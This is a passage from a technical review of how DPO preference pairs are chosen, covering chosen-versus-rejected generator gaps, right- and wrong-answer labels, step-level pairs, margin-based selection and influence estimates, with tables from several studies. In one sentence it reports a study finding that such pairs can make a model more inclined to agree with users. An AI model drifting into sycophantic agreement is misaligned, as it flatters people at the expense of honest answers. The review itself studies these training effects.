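| Factuality | Using the values and conditions in the problem | Invented data, ignored conditions |
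| Strategy coherence | A plan that suits the problem | The wrong theorem, circular logic |
| Step coherence | Steps that follow from the ones before | Unexplained leaps, numbers from nowhere |
| Computational precision | Correct arithmetic and algebra | Sign errors, slips in calculation |
| Signal-to-noise | Steps that advance the solution | Digressions, repeated work, commentary |

The gap on each dimension is the chosen trace's average over five ratings minus the rejected trace's, and it can be at most 4. The dimensions overlap. For example, Response B in the pencil problem adds the 15 pencils instead of subtracting them, and a judge could reasonably mark it down for factuality, strategy or step coherence.

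### A wider gap between the generators

Lee and colleagues first tested whether traces from weaker models could improve Nemotron-8B, which already solved 91% of MATH-500, a sample of competition problems. In each preference pair, they labeled the trace from s1-7B as chosen and the trace from the smaller s1-3B as rejected, without checking either answer. On AIME 2024, a hard competition, s1-7B solves 18.5% of the problems and Nemotron-8B solves 61.0%. DPO on these pairs still helped Nemotron-8B about as much as DPO on right and wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model. SFT on the s1-7B traces made Nemotron-8B worse.

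*Olmo 3* reports a similar contrast with a stronger generator. SFT on traces from Qwen3 32B lowered the model's scores, but DPO on the same traces, paired with rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, improved its maths and code.

Lee and colleagues then varied the model that generated the chosen traces, keeping s1-3B as the source of every rejected trace. The table gives the average sample-level gaps.

| Chosen model | Step coherence | Factuality | Computational precision | Strategy coherence | Signal-to-noise |
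|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-7B | 0.96 | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| s1-14B | 1.60 | 1.54 | 1.39 | 1.44 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron-4B | 1.77 | 1.68 | 1.56 | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| Nemotron-8B | 2.01 | 1.70 | 1.71 | 1.74 | 1.18 |
| s1-32B | 2.00 | 1.71 | 1.67 | 1.76 | 1.21 |
| Nemotron-49B | 2.08 | 1.77 | 1.69 | 1.81 | 1.34 |

A stronger chosen model made little difference to the trained model's maths scores, but it raised scores on LiveCodeBench, TheoremQA (questions about theorems in maths, physics and engineering) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). Lee and colleagues group the last two tests as STEM. They suggest that Nemotron-8B had little left to gain in maths, and attribute the other improvements to the wider sample-level gaps.

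The experiment can't separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the chosen traces' quality. The rejected traces never changed, so the gap grew as the chosen traces improved, and we would expect the same results if Pan and colleagues are right that chosen quality matters most. The ratings also level off while the generators keep improving. Nemotron-49B scores 77.0 on MMLU-Pro and Nemotron-8B scores 57.7, yet their step-coherence gaps over s1-3B differ by only 0.07. If the model learned more from the 49B traces, these ratings explain little of the difference.

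The chosen models differ in other ways too. When Nemotron-8B wrote the chosen traces, the model was learning to prefer its own output, whereas the s1 traces came from another model family. The trained model can also pick up a generator's habits along with its abilities. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that pairs made with the size rule can make a model more inclined to agree with users, even though the data is unrelated to agreement.

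Lee and colleagues ran the scaling experiment with both KTO and DPO, but used only DPO afterwards because it had done better in early tests. They gave both methods the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁸. KTO usually needs a higher rate than DPO, so this may have put KTO at a disadvantage.

### Right and wrong answers as labels

Preference pairs in maths are usually labelled by correctness. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) defends this practice by arguing that a checker always gives the same result for the same answer, while a judge model adds noise.

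To find out how much this label matters, Lee and colleagues used Nemotron-4B to generate all the traces for 3,500 problems. They built four datasets, one for each combination of right and wrong answers, and trained Nemotron-8B on each.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Maths, average of seven tests | STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 73.0 | 57.26 |
| Right | Right | between 71.9 and 73.0 | 56.72 |
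| Wrong | Wrong | 71.9 | 57.09 |
| Wrong | Right | between 71.9 and 73.0 | 56.63 |
| No DPO | | 71.1 | about 56.65 |

Maths scores were higher after training on each of the four datasets, including the one that taught the model to prefer wrong answers to right ones. The best and worst datasets differed by only 1.1 points. The wrong-over-right dataset did not raise the STEM score if the baseline is the plain average of the model's TheoremQA and MMLU-Pro scores.

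Lee and colleagues point out that STEM scores were higher when the rejected answer was wrong. The difference averages 0.5 points, compared with 0.1 points when the chosen answer was right. They think learning to avoid flawed reasoning may transfer better than learning to imitate correct solutions. However, all the STEM scores fall within 0.63 points of each other, and ten more correct answers on TheoremQA's 800 questions would be enough to produce that gap.

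Chance could also explain part of the maths result. If every answer were an independent draw at Nemotron-8B's accuracy, the average over the seven tests would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, and the difference between two models about 1.0, given the tests' usual sizes and the number of samples per problem. The real error is probably smaller, because a model solves many problems almost every time and fails others almost every time. But the four gains are only 0.8 to 1.9 points, and all are measured against the same score for the original model, so an unluckily low score would make every dataset look useful.

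The paper and its appendices report no repeated runs with different random seeds, which would show how much the results vary. Lee and colleagues also kept the best saved version of each model from just before training converged, and they don't say which data they used to pick it. If they compared five equally good versions, each with an error of 0.7 points, the best would appear about 0.8 points better than it really was, an advantage the original model didn't have.

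### Why would preferring wrong answers help?

Lee and colleagues infer that much of the signal must lie in the reasoning, since the model improved even on pairs whose labels favoured wrong answers over right ones. But these pairs could teach better reasoning only if the traces with wrong answers were better reasoned than those with right answers to the same problems. That seems unlikely, because wrong answers usually come from a bad step or a slip. Lee and colleagues give no quality ratings for these pairs.

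We can estimate how much of the gain depended on the labels by comparing a normal run with one where the chosen and rejected responses are swapped. The swap exactly reverses DPO's first update, so any small gain that comes from the direction of the labels should become a loss of similar size. Averaging the two results cancels this effect and leaves the part they share. In maths, the gain was 1.9 points with right answers preferred and between 0.8 and 1.9 with wrong ones preferred. The shared part is therefore at least 1.35 points, and the labels account for at most 0.55.

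This estimate assumes that both runs used the same pairs, which Lee and colleagues don't specify, and that training changed the model little enough for the reversal to hold approximately. If so, most of the maths gain came from something that doesn't depend on which trace was chosen. A learned preference for better reasoning, or for longer or shorter traces, can't explain that part of the gain because it would reverse with the labels. Trace length could still have affected the experiments with different generators, where Lee and colleagues didn't control it.

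One general effect of DPO may be to make a model more consistent. If a model goes from solving a problem in 60% of attempts to solving it in 70%, its average score rises even though it can't solve anything new. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains models to reason in a formal language that a program can check, found gains of roughly this kind when it compared DPO with SFT on the same datasets. Its two 4-billion-parameter models solved 7,213 of the same problems. The DPO model alone solved another 25, and the SFT model alone solved another 8. DPO's more consistent advantage was in reliability across repeated attempts and in the quality of the traces.

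Those models learned from ordinary labels, so the result doesn't show that DPO improves consistency regardless of how the answers are labelled. Lee and colleagues could use their own data to test whether training only made the model more consistent, since they sampled 16 answers per problem on three of the maths tests. If it did, the model's average accuracy would rise while the share of problems solved at least once stayed the same.

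But DPO doesn't always improve maths scores. In *BPO* (2025), plain DPO averaged 41.0 on five competition tests, while an SFT version of the same base model averaged 44.4. Most of that difference came from four of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, training on the original labels raised the average score slightly, and the reversed-pair control lowered it slightly. So any general benefit must depend on the model, the data or the training settings.

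Lee and colleagues didn't try labelling the same right and wrong traces at random, which could separate these explanations. If the gain survived random labelling, it would be a general effect of training. On present evidence, the wrong-over-right result fits a general effect, or a combination of chance and the choice of saved model, better than it fits learning from reasoning quality.

### Preferring one wrong answer to another

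Pairs in which both answers are wrong avoid part of this problem, because the chosen answer can still be closer to the truth. For example, if the shortest path through a network has length 5, a path of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, used differences like this to train Llama-3-8B on four tasks: finding shortest paths, writing biographies, answering commonsense questions and filling three blanks in a knowledge puzzle. In the puzzle, answers with more correct blanks counted as less wrong.

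Yao and colleagues discarded every correct answer and had GPT-4o compare or score the wrong ones. They then ran DPO on 4,000 pairs in each run, drawn either from Llama-3-8B's own answers or from those of three models. Over eight runs, accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 points. The answers that remained wrong also became less wrong on average.

More accurate labels didn't reliably produce larger gains. The best results came from the 10% of pairs with the widest gaps in GPT-4o's scores. In tests across several models' answers, the labels on such pairs agreed with the correctness measure 71% of the time. Training on them raised accuracy by 6.0 points with the model's own answers and 7.0 with answers from three models, compared with 4.1 and 4.9 for labels taken directly from the correctness measure. The wide gaps may have made up for the labelling errors, since the perfectly labelled pairs included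 many small differences. Yao and colleagues ran no test with random or reversed labels, so some of the gain could again be a general effect of training.

They also trained on right-over-wrong pairs for three of the tasks. In the next table, the wrong-over-wrong row shows the highest accuracy from the eight runs, so it overstates how well that method typically does.

| Training data | Knowledge puzzle | Commonsense | Shortest path |
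|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 66.9 | 14.2 |
| Wrong over wrong, best run | 62.7 | 69.8 | 30.3 |
| Right over wrong, own answers | 80.5 | 69.2 | 15.3 |
| Right over wrong, three models' answers | 78.7 | 71.1 | 26.8 |

Correct answers added about 25 points on the knowledge puzzle but made little difference on commonsense questions. On shortest paths, the model's own correct answers barely helped, perhaps because it had so few of them. Lee and colleagues' finding that correctness matters little may therefore apply only to models that already solve most of the training task, as Nemotron-8B did.

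The wrong-over-wrong gains didn't carry over well to other tasks. On two related tasks that Yao and colleagues left out of training, accuracy rose by an average of only 0.2 points, though wrong answers became less wrong. The test sets were also small, with roughly 40 to 60 questions per task.

### Selecting pairs by the quality of their reasoning

Lee and colleagues' other argument for reasoning quality comes from a data selection experiment. They took 16,500 pairs in which the s1-32B trace was chosen over the s1-3B trace, ranked them by the gap on each of the five dimensions, and trained on the top 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000.

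Training on 1,000 pairs raised scores by up to 2 points on the easier maths tests, 2.3 on the harder ones and 0.8 in STEM. On the harder maths tests, the model averaged 56.4 before training and about 60 after training on all the pairs, so the best set of 1,000 gave nearly two-thirds of the full gain with 6% of the data. Every set of 5,000 pairs produced scores within 0.65 points of those from the full dataset. Lee and colleagues found that step coherence was the most consistently useful basis for selecting pairs.

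The paper reports no comparison with a random subset of the same size, so we can't tell whether selection helped. Any 5,000 pairs might have done as well as all 16,500 if the model had already learned most of what it could from the data.

It is also hard to credit step coherence specifically. Of the 1,000 pairs with the widest gaps in step coherence, 87% were also among the 1,000 with the widest gaps in strategy coherence, so any difference between those two runs came from the 129 pairs that differed or from chance. Even the least similar sets shown for this size, selected for factuality and signal-to-noise, shared 28% of their pairs, while two random sets would share about 6%. Lee and colleagues also did not control for whether the answers were correct. When one response in a pair has excellent reasoning and the other has very poor reasoning, often one answer will be right and the other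 wrong.

Lu, Zhu and Yu (2025), in *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, compare training on near-miss pairs with training on random pairs. They built an automatic checker that scores six kinds of error, such as missing steps, contradictions and a wrong final answer. They used it to select about 10,000 pairs whose rejected solution was a near miss, meaning the model found it plausible but it contained a definite flaw. They drew the random pairs from those in which the chosen answer was right and the rejected one wrong. Both runs used the same number of training steps and the same optimisation settings.

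| Starting model (1.5 billion parameters) | MATH: before | Random pairs | Near misses | GSM8K: before | Random pairs | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 55.3 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5 after SFT on maths | 65.2 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 76.3 | 77.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5 Math Instruct | 76.2 | 75.3 | 77.7 | 83.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 |

Training on near misses produced scores 1.6 to 3.0 points higher than training on random pairs in all six comparisons. The scores are averages over three runs for near misses and five for random pairs, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.7 points. Training on random pairs lowered every model's MATH score. Lu and colleagues attribute this drop to right answers with flawed reasoning and wrong answers with mostly sound reasoning, both of which they expect to be more common on harder problems.

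Both datasets generally preferred right answers to wrong ones, so this is better evidence than the wrong-over-right result that something beyond the final answer matters. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning. Lu and colleagues also gave some near misses more weight during training, and their selection changed the chosen solutions as well as the rejected ones. Near misses may also be closer to correct solutions in length and layout, which would leave fewer irrelevant differences to learn from.

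Lee and colleagues selected for the widest gaps in reasoning quality, while Lu and colleagues discarded solutions that were almost entirely wrong and kept those with a few decisive errors. Only Lu and colleagues' rule has beaten random selection in these experiments.

### Comparing single steps

An example from Lu and colleagues shows why whole solutions make crude training data. John buys four notebooks at $3 each with a 10% discount and pays with a $20 bill. The rejected solution correctly works out the discount per notebook, the total discount and the discounted price of $10.80, but its last step subtracts the original $12 from $20 and gives $8.00 in change instead of $9.20.

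DPO's updates for the chosen and rejected solutions cancel only where both start with the same text. Here the chosen solution takes 10% off the total, while the rejected one works out the discount for each notebook, so the wording differs from the second step onwards. The update therefore pushes down the probability of three valid steps in the rejected solution along with its final mistake.

*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues that correctness labels make this worse. Because the right solution is always preferred, training keeps pushing the wrong solution's probability towards zero, however large β is. Right and wrong solutions often share much of their text, so this can damage reasoning that the model needs.

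Step-DPO (2024) compares single steps instead. According to *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), the prompt contains the problem and all the correct steps up to the first mistake. The chosen response is a correct next step, and the rejected response is the incorrect one. For the notebook problem, the prompt would include the discounted price, and the model would learn to prefer "20 − 10.80 = 9.20" to "20 − 12 = 8.00". The loss does not directly penalize the earlier steps.

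*Full-Step-DPO* extends the idea by training a separate model to score every step and using those scores in the loss. In its experiments, plain DPO lowered maths scores for some models, Step-DPO brought small gains, and Full-Step-DPO brought larger ones. *MDPO* (2025) combines pairs of whole solutions with pairs of smaller parts and reports gains on GSM8K and MATH.

These results suggest that models learn more about maths when the pair shows where a solution went wrong. They don't necessarily contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that correctness matters little, because labelling the final answer is different from labelling each step. A wrong final answer marks the whole solution as bad, even if only one step is wrong.

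Step pairs also remove much of the difference in length and layout between the two responses, which could account for part of their advantage. They would test step coherence more directly than ratings of whole traces. For example, researchers could offer two correct next steps of similar length, one that follows from the working so far and one that skips part of the argument. A model that improved by learning to prefer the first kind would have learned from coherence, because both steps would be correct.

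## Should training use pairs with large margins or small ones?

Studies of general preference data disagree, as the maths studies do, about whether wide gaps or near misses make better training pairs. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues call the findings contradictory, since some favour easy pairs with a large margin and others favour hard pairs with a small one. Part of the contradiction arises because the teams measured different kinds of margin.

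### Two margins that can disagree

The score margin depends on an outside judge's scores and stays the same throughout training, while the implicit margin depends on the model's own probabilities, so it differs between models and changes with every training step. Either margin is positive when it agrees with the label and negative when it contradicts the label.

Suppose that both margins are on the same scale:

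| Pair | Score margin | Implicit margin | DPO weight | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +3 | 0.05 | The model has already learned it |
| B | +4 | +0.1 | 0.48 | Informative: a clear difference that the model doesn't yet recognise |
| C | +4 | −3 | 0.95 | Too hard for the model, or mislabelled |
| D | −3 | −3 | 0.95 | Probably mislabelled, since both margins contradict the label |

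A rule that favours large score margins keeps pairs A, B and C. A "small" implicit margin can mean two things, which lead to different selections. A rule that favours implicit margins close to zero keeps only B, while a rule that takes the lowest ones first, counting −3 as lower than 0.1, starts with C and D.

Pair C is the hardest to interpret. The judge may have made a mistake, or the chosen response may be better for reasons the model hasn't learned. We can't tell which from the two margins alone, so we'd need a third check, such as a program that verifies the answer.

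Every implicit margin is zero before training, so researchers who want to select pairs by implicit margin train the model briefly first, use another model's margins, or use a different formula.

### Large margins as protection against wrong labels

The main argument for training on pairs with large score margins is that their labels are wrong less often. Suppose a reward model supplies the labels, and its measured margin is the true difference between two responses plus a random error. If the true difference and the error both have a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the label is wrong 44% of the time when the measured margin is 0.2, 24% when it is 1, and 2% when it is 3.

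Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) use a simplified model in *Less is More* to argue that label errors lead a model to underestimate how strongly a response's features predict preferences, and that selecting pairs with large margins pushes the estimates back up.

They tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs at a time from three datasets: TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts), Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. The score margins came from a reward model. To get the implicit margins, they trained a small model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs and compared it with the same model before that training. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to reference responses.

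| Training pairs | TL;DR | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Score margin: most positive | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Score margin: near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Score margin: most negative | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Implicit margin: most positive | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margin: near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Implicit margin: most negative | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
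| Both margins large | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| All pairs | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Pairs with margins near zero did worse than random pairs in all six comparisons, by 3 to 10 points. Pairs with the most negative margins did far worse, by 15 to 57 points. Pairs that contradict their labels are therefore much more harmful than pairs that are merely close. Neither type of margin was reliable alone, since large score margins didn't help on Anthropic-HH and large implicit margins did serious harm on TL;DR.

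Deng and colleagues combine the margins by converting each into a probability that the label is right, then applying Bayes' rule as if the two sources made independent errors. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give a combined probability of 0.97, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.5, so a pair needs support from both sources. The two margins were only weakly correlated, so the second source adds information. Many pairs with a high implicit margin had a strongly negative score margin.

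The loss fell about as quickly on the pairs with the most negative margins as on those with the most positive ones. Wrong labels aren't necessarily hard to learn. If every pair in a training set is reversed, the labels may still agree with one another, and the model can learn the reversed preference.

In a larger test, Deng and colleagues kept 6,000 pairs, about 10% of the data. They trained two versions of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and on a variant with responses sampled from a Llama model. On AlpacaEval 2 with length control, training on the selected pairs scored 4.9 to 10.1 points higher than training on random ones, but only 1.4 to 4.1 points higher than training on the full dataset. Without length control, the gain over the full dataset was about 4 points. On the original UltraFeedback data, selecting pairs by large implicit margins alone scored within 0.3 points of the combined rule.

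Pairs selected this way also beat the full dataset when Deng and colleagues used KTO, so the benefit isn't specific to DPO's loss.

DPO soon gives easy pairs less weight, but a low β delays this. With β at 0.01, Deng and colleagues matched the results of training on the full dataset using only 3,000 selected pairs.

Djuhera and colleagues also used reward-model scores to curate data. They built a mixture called UltraMix from the five public datasets they had scored, leaving out noisy and redundant pairs. It was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and gave better results on the main benchmarks. They also considered prompt quality when choosing pairs, so we can't credit the improvement to margins alone.

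### Do the hardest pairs help or harm?

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, instead recommend pairs with small implicit margins. They point out that DPO gives these pairs more weight, and argue that models learn more from them. They took the margins from a Llama 3 model that had already had preference training, kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins, and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on them. The table gives the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

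| Dataset | Lowest implicit margins, 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human preferences) | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The selected pairs beat random ones in all four comparisons, but only by 0.9 to 1.3 points. With 805 test prompts, an ordinary win rate near 18% has a standard error of up to 1.4 points. The consistent direction of the gains is suggestive, but no single gain is convincing. The comparison with the full dataset is less useful, because on Skywork even a random 10% of the pairs did better than all of them.

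The argument about weights also doesn't fit the procedure, because it concerns the implicit margin of the model being trained, and Qi and colleagues measured the margin with a different model. When training of Tülu-3-8B-SFT starts, every pair has a weight of 0.5, regardless of its margin under another model. Wang and colleagues compared pairs by weight and found that a large weight doesn't make a pair useful, even when the weight comes from the model being trained.

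A more serious problem is that Qi and colleagues' ranking puts the most negative margins first, although their theory excludes negative margins because they indicate a reversed preference. Djuhera and colleagues' reward model scored the rejected response higher in 20–30% of UltraFeedback pairs. If the Llama 3 model did so equally often, every pair in the selected 10% would have a negative margin, and the experiment would have tested pairs like C and D, not close calls.

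In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% across four models trained on UltraFeedback. They measured difficulty by validation loss, the loss on pairs held out of training. A high DPO loss means a very negative implicit margin, so their most difficult pairs resemble the ones that Qi and colleagues choose first. Selective DPO, which drops the difficult pairs, improved win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9–16% over ordinary DPO.

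Gao and colleagues attribute the harm from hard pairs to the model's limited ability. They found that models learn the pairs in a similar order across runs, and that more capable models can cope with harder pairs. Mislabelled pairs would also have a high loss and be learned late. But a wrong label stays wrong in a larger model, so if larger models benefit from pairs that harm smaller ones, label errors can't be the whole explanation.

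Qi and colleagues tested a version of Gao and colleagues' method and found it no better than random selection on any of the four datasets. This may not have been a fair test, because they describe the method as favouring large margins and low reward-model uncertainty, whereas Gao and colleagues describe removing only the pairs that are too difficult. Qi and colleagues also kept only a tenth of the data, which is a much stricter filter than removing the hardest pairs.

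### Pairs the model has yet to learn

A large score margin and a small implicit margin can go together, as in pair B. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, look for such pairs by ranking the data on

alignment potential = |score margin| − |implicit margin|.

Alignment potential is based on DPO's ideal solution, where the implicit margin equals the true difference in reward. The distance between the two therefore measures how much the model still has to learn. Pairs A, B, C and D have alignment potentials of 1, 3.9, 1 and 0, so B ranks first.

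Without the absolute values, C would score 7 and come first. This is risky because it can favour mislabelled pairs. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 above the correct one, while the language model scored the correct one 5.5 higher. The plain difference between the margins is 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so the mislabelled pair would look very valuable. Its alignment potential, which uses the absolute values, is only 0.7, below the average. But the absolute values also lower the rank of correctly labelled pairs that are hard for the model.

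Huang and colleagues tested the rule on responses to UltraFeedback prompts, with labels from a reward model. They kept the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. Compared with training on a random 40%, training on the selected pairs raised length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores by 2.5 and 6.2 points, respectively. It raised scores on Arena-Hard, another set of open-ended prompts with a judge model, by 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting only by large score margins or only by small implicit margins also improved the models, but by less.

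These runs mainly used SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length. The implicit margins also came from SimPO's formula, which gives non-zero values before training. These margins show which response is already more probable per token under the model, not what the model has learned from preferences.

Alignment potential had a smaller advantage in a test with DPO. Huang and colleagues had the models rewrite 10,000 prompts and created new pairs from the rewritten prompts. They then selected 10,000 pairs by either score margin or alignment potential and added them to an initial set of 10,000. Selecting by alignment potential gave length-controlled win rates of 42.8 for Llama and 63.9 for Gemma, compared with 40.0 and 63.3 for score margin. But adding 10,000 unselected UltraFeedback pairs instead worked nearly as well, with win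 rates of 42.7 and 62.6.

They also prove that training on the pairs furthest from their target margins takes less than half as many steps as training on random pairs. The proof assumes that the true rewards are known and that each response has its own adjustable parameter. It therefore supports the rule's efficiency when the scores are right, but does not cover cases where they are wrong.

### Estimating a pair's influence

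A pair's margin is an indirect measure of its usefulness. A direct measure would compare the results of a model trained on the full dataset with those of a model trained without that pair. Doing this for every pair in a dataset of 5,000 would take 5,001 training runs. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the difference from gradients.

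For any pair, let u be DPO's update, the weighted difference between the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. The estimate takes three steps:

1. Compute u for each pair in a validation set and average the results. Call the average v. It is the direction that would most quickly lower the loss on the validation set.
2. Compute u for the training pair.
3. Take the dot product of u and v.

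A positive result means that a small step on the training pair should also lower the validation loss. Suppose the model has only two parameters and v is (0.4, 0.2). A training pair with u = (0.3, 0.1) has an influence of 0.14. If the implicit margin is zero, reversing the pair's label gives u = (−0.3, −0.1) and an influence of −0.14. A pair with u = (0.1, −0.2) has no influence, because its update is at right angles to v. The full formula also corrects for the curvature of the loss, but Zhang and colleagues omit this correction because it takes too much computation for a large model.

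In one experiment, researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B, on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs and used another 3,000 for validation. They divided the training pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on each third. Training on the lowest third raised the loss on a separate set of 300 pairs. Training on the highest third lowered the loss at first and then raised it. Only training on the middle third lowered it steadily.

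Zhang and colleagues conclude that pairs with moderate influence are the most valuable. They attribute the failure of the third with the highest influence to overfitting. Training on those pairs greatly widened the margins of a few test pairs but narrowed those of many others, so the average margin rose even as the loss got worse. The validation labels also contain mistakes, so a pair that matches them unusually well isn't necessarily a good one.

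Even on the 1-billion-parameter model, computing the influence of 5,000 pairs took about ten hours. Zhang and colleagues replaced influence with two measures that took five minutes to compute. One is the model's implicit margin after a short period of training. The other is the pair's loss under that model minus its loss under a copy trained on the validation set. They kept pairs in the middle range of both measures, which left 52–64% of the UltraFeedback training data.

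The next table shows how often the AlpacaEval judge preferred the model trained on each 64% selection to the SFT model it started from, controlling for length.

| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4 | 63.9 |
| Random | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| Selected with a reward model | 83.8 | 69.4 |
| Middle range of both measures | 87.1 | 71.5 |

For both models, selecting pairs with a reward model produced more than half of the improvement over training on the full data. The middle-range method also had extra information from a model trained on a fifth of the original pairs that Zhang and colleagues had set aside. In the same setup, selecting by Huang and colleagues' alignment potential scored 80.9 with Llama, well below the middle-range method, and 71.1 with Qwen, about the same as the middle-range method.

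Zhang and colleagues also argue that a pair's value depends on the model. Their formula implies this because both u and v depend on the model's parameters. Their method also selected more similar pairs for models from the same family than for models from different families. But different selections don't prove that a pair useful to one model harms another. Training each model on the pairs chosen for the other would be a more direct test. Qi and colleagues ran a similar test for reward models. They used three different model families to select Skywork pairs, and the resulting reward models scored between 74.9 and 75.9 on the same benchmark. Some of a pair's value therefore seems to carry over between models.

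### Putting the margin into the loss

Selection either keeps a pair or drops it. A loss can instead take the margin into account while training on every pair. SimPO does this in a simple way, by subtracting a constant γ from its implicit margin:

loss = −log σ(implicit margin − γ).

SimPO's margin term γ changes the weight on a pair to σ(γ − implicit margin). If γ is 1, a pair that the model already ranks correctly by 0.5 has a weight of 0.62, compared with 0.38 without γ, so the model must rank each pair correctly by a wider margin before the pair loses influence. But γ is the same for every pair, so SimPO requires the same extra margin whether the chosen response is much better or barely better.

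A loss can also set a separate target for each pair. The version of DPO in Huang and colleagues' proof treats the score margin as evidence of how often people would prefer the chosen response. Its update is in proportion to

σ(score margin) − σ(implicit margin),

which is zero when the two margins match. Ordinary DPO replaces the first term with 1, as if the score margin were infinite. For pairs A, B, C and D, the adaptive weights are 0.03, 0.46, 0.93 and 0. The loss ignores D, which ordinary DPO would give a weight of 0.95. If a pair has a score margin of 0.2 and an implicit margin of 2, the weight is −0.33, so training narrows a margin that has grown too large.

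Pair C still has a weight of 0.93. The adaptive loss corrects labels that the scores contradict, but it can't detect errors in the scores. If the same reward model supplied both the labels and the scores, they always agree, and the loss can only reduce the weight of pairs with similar scores.

Deng and colleagues compared training on their selected pairs with training on all the data under three modified losses: SimPO, β-DPO (which varies β during training) and α-DPO (which adapts the target margin). Selection raised both the raw and length-controlled win rates by more than the modified losses did, which mainly raised the length-controlled rate. The runs with selected pairs used β = 0.01, so the low β may account for some of their advantage.

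### How much of the conflict remains?

| Work | Source of the implicit margin or loss | Pairs it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | A small model after DPO on 2,000 pairs | Large positive score and implicit margins |
| Qi and colleagues | A separate model with full preference training | The lowest implicit margins, including negative ones |
| Gao and colleagues | Loss on held-out pairs | All but the most difficult |
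| Huang and colleagues | The model to be trained, using SimPO's formula | Large score margins with small implicit margins |
| Zhang and colleagues | The model to be trained, after a short period of training | The middle range of implicit margin and loss difference |

Much of the conflict comes from whether the model had already trained on the pairs it rated. The small model in Deng and colleagues' experiment had seen few of them, so its margins were a mostly independent check on the labels, and a large implicit margin suggests that the label is right. The model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had already trained on the pairs, so a large margin may only show that it has learned them. It can make sense to favour large margins in the first case and avoid them in the second.

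Label error rates explain more of the disagreement over margins. Selecting pairs by score margin also selects for correct labels, so an experiment that varies only the margin cutoff can't separate the effect of margin from the effect of label accuracy. Results from reasoning tasks suggest that accurate labels make close pairs more useful, since near misses worked well with Lu and colleagues' automatic checker, while wide gaps worked best with Yao and colleagues' GPT-4 scores. Pan and colleagues' experiments also suggest this, since widening the gap added little once the chosen responses were good.

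There is less evidence on how the model's ability affects which pairs to use. On AlpacaEval 2 with length control, training on the pairs Deng and colleagues selected beat training on the full dataset by 6.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 0.2 for Qwen2.5-14B. The pairs they removed may have been less harmful to the larger model, as Gao and colleagues would predict. But this is one comparison between two models, and without length control the larger model still gained 2.9 points from the selection.

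Two studies still disagree about the pairs in UltraFeedback with the lowest implicit margins. Deng and colleagues found that models trained on these pairs scored 46 points below models trained on random ones, while Qi and colleagues found that they scored about 1 point above. The two teams used different tests and trained different models, but those differences seem too small to reverse the result. A more likely cause is the model used to compute the margins. Deng and colleagues used a small model trained on UltraFeedback itself, so its lowest margins probably mark labels that contradict the rest of the dataset. Qi and colleagues used a model that had learned its preferences from other data, so its lowest margins may include many pairs with sound labels. Repeating both experiments with these two models swapped would test this explanation.

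Until someone does, it is safer to remove pairs when both margins contradict the label, and then to favour pairs with clear differences that the model has not yet learned. Pairs with small margins are a reasonable choice when a reliable check has confirmed their labels. Any such rule should also outperform a random selection of the same size, since training on less data sometimes improves results by itself.

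## How much of the gain is length and formatting?

Preference training often makes a model's answers longer, and judges often prefer longer answers, so a rise in win rate may have little to do with quality. Annotators may favour long responses when they label the data, and the benchmark's judge may favour them when it scores the model. Length can also affect training through the DPO loss, which adds up changes in log-probability over every token.

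### Length in the labels, the loss and the score

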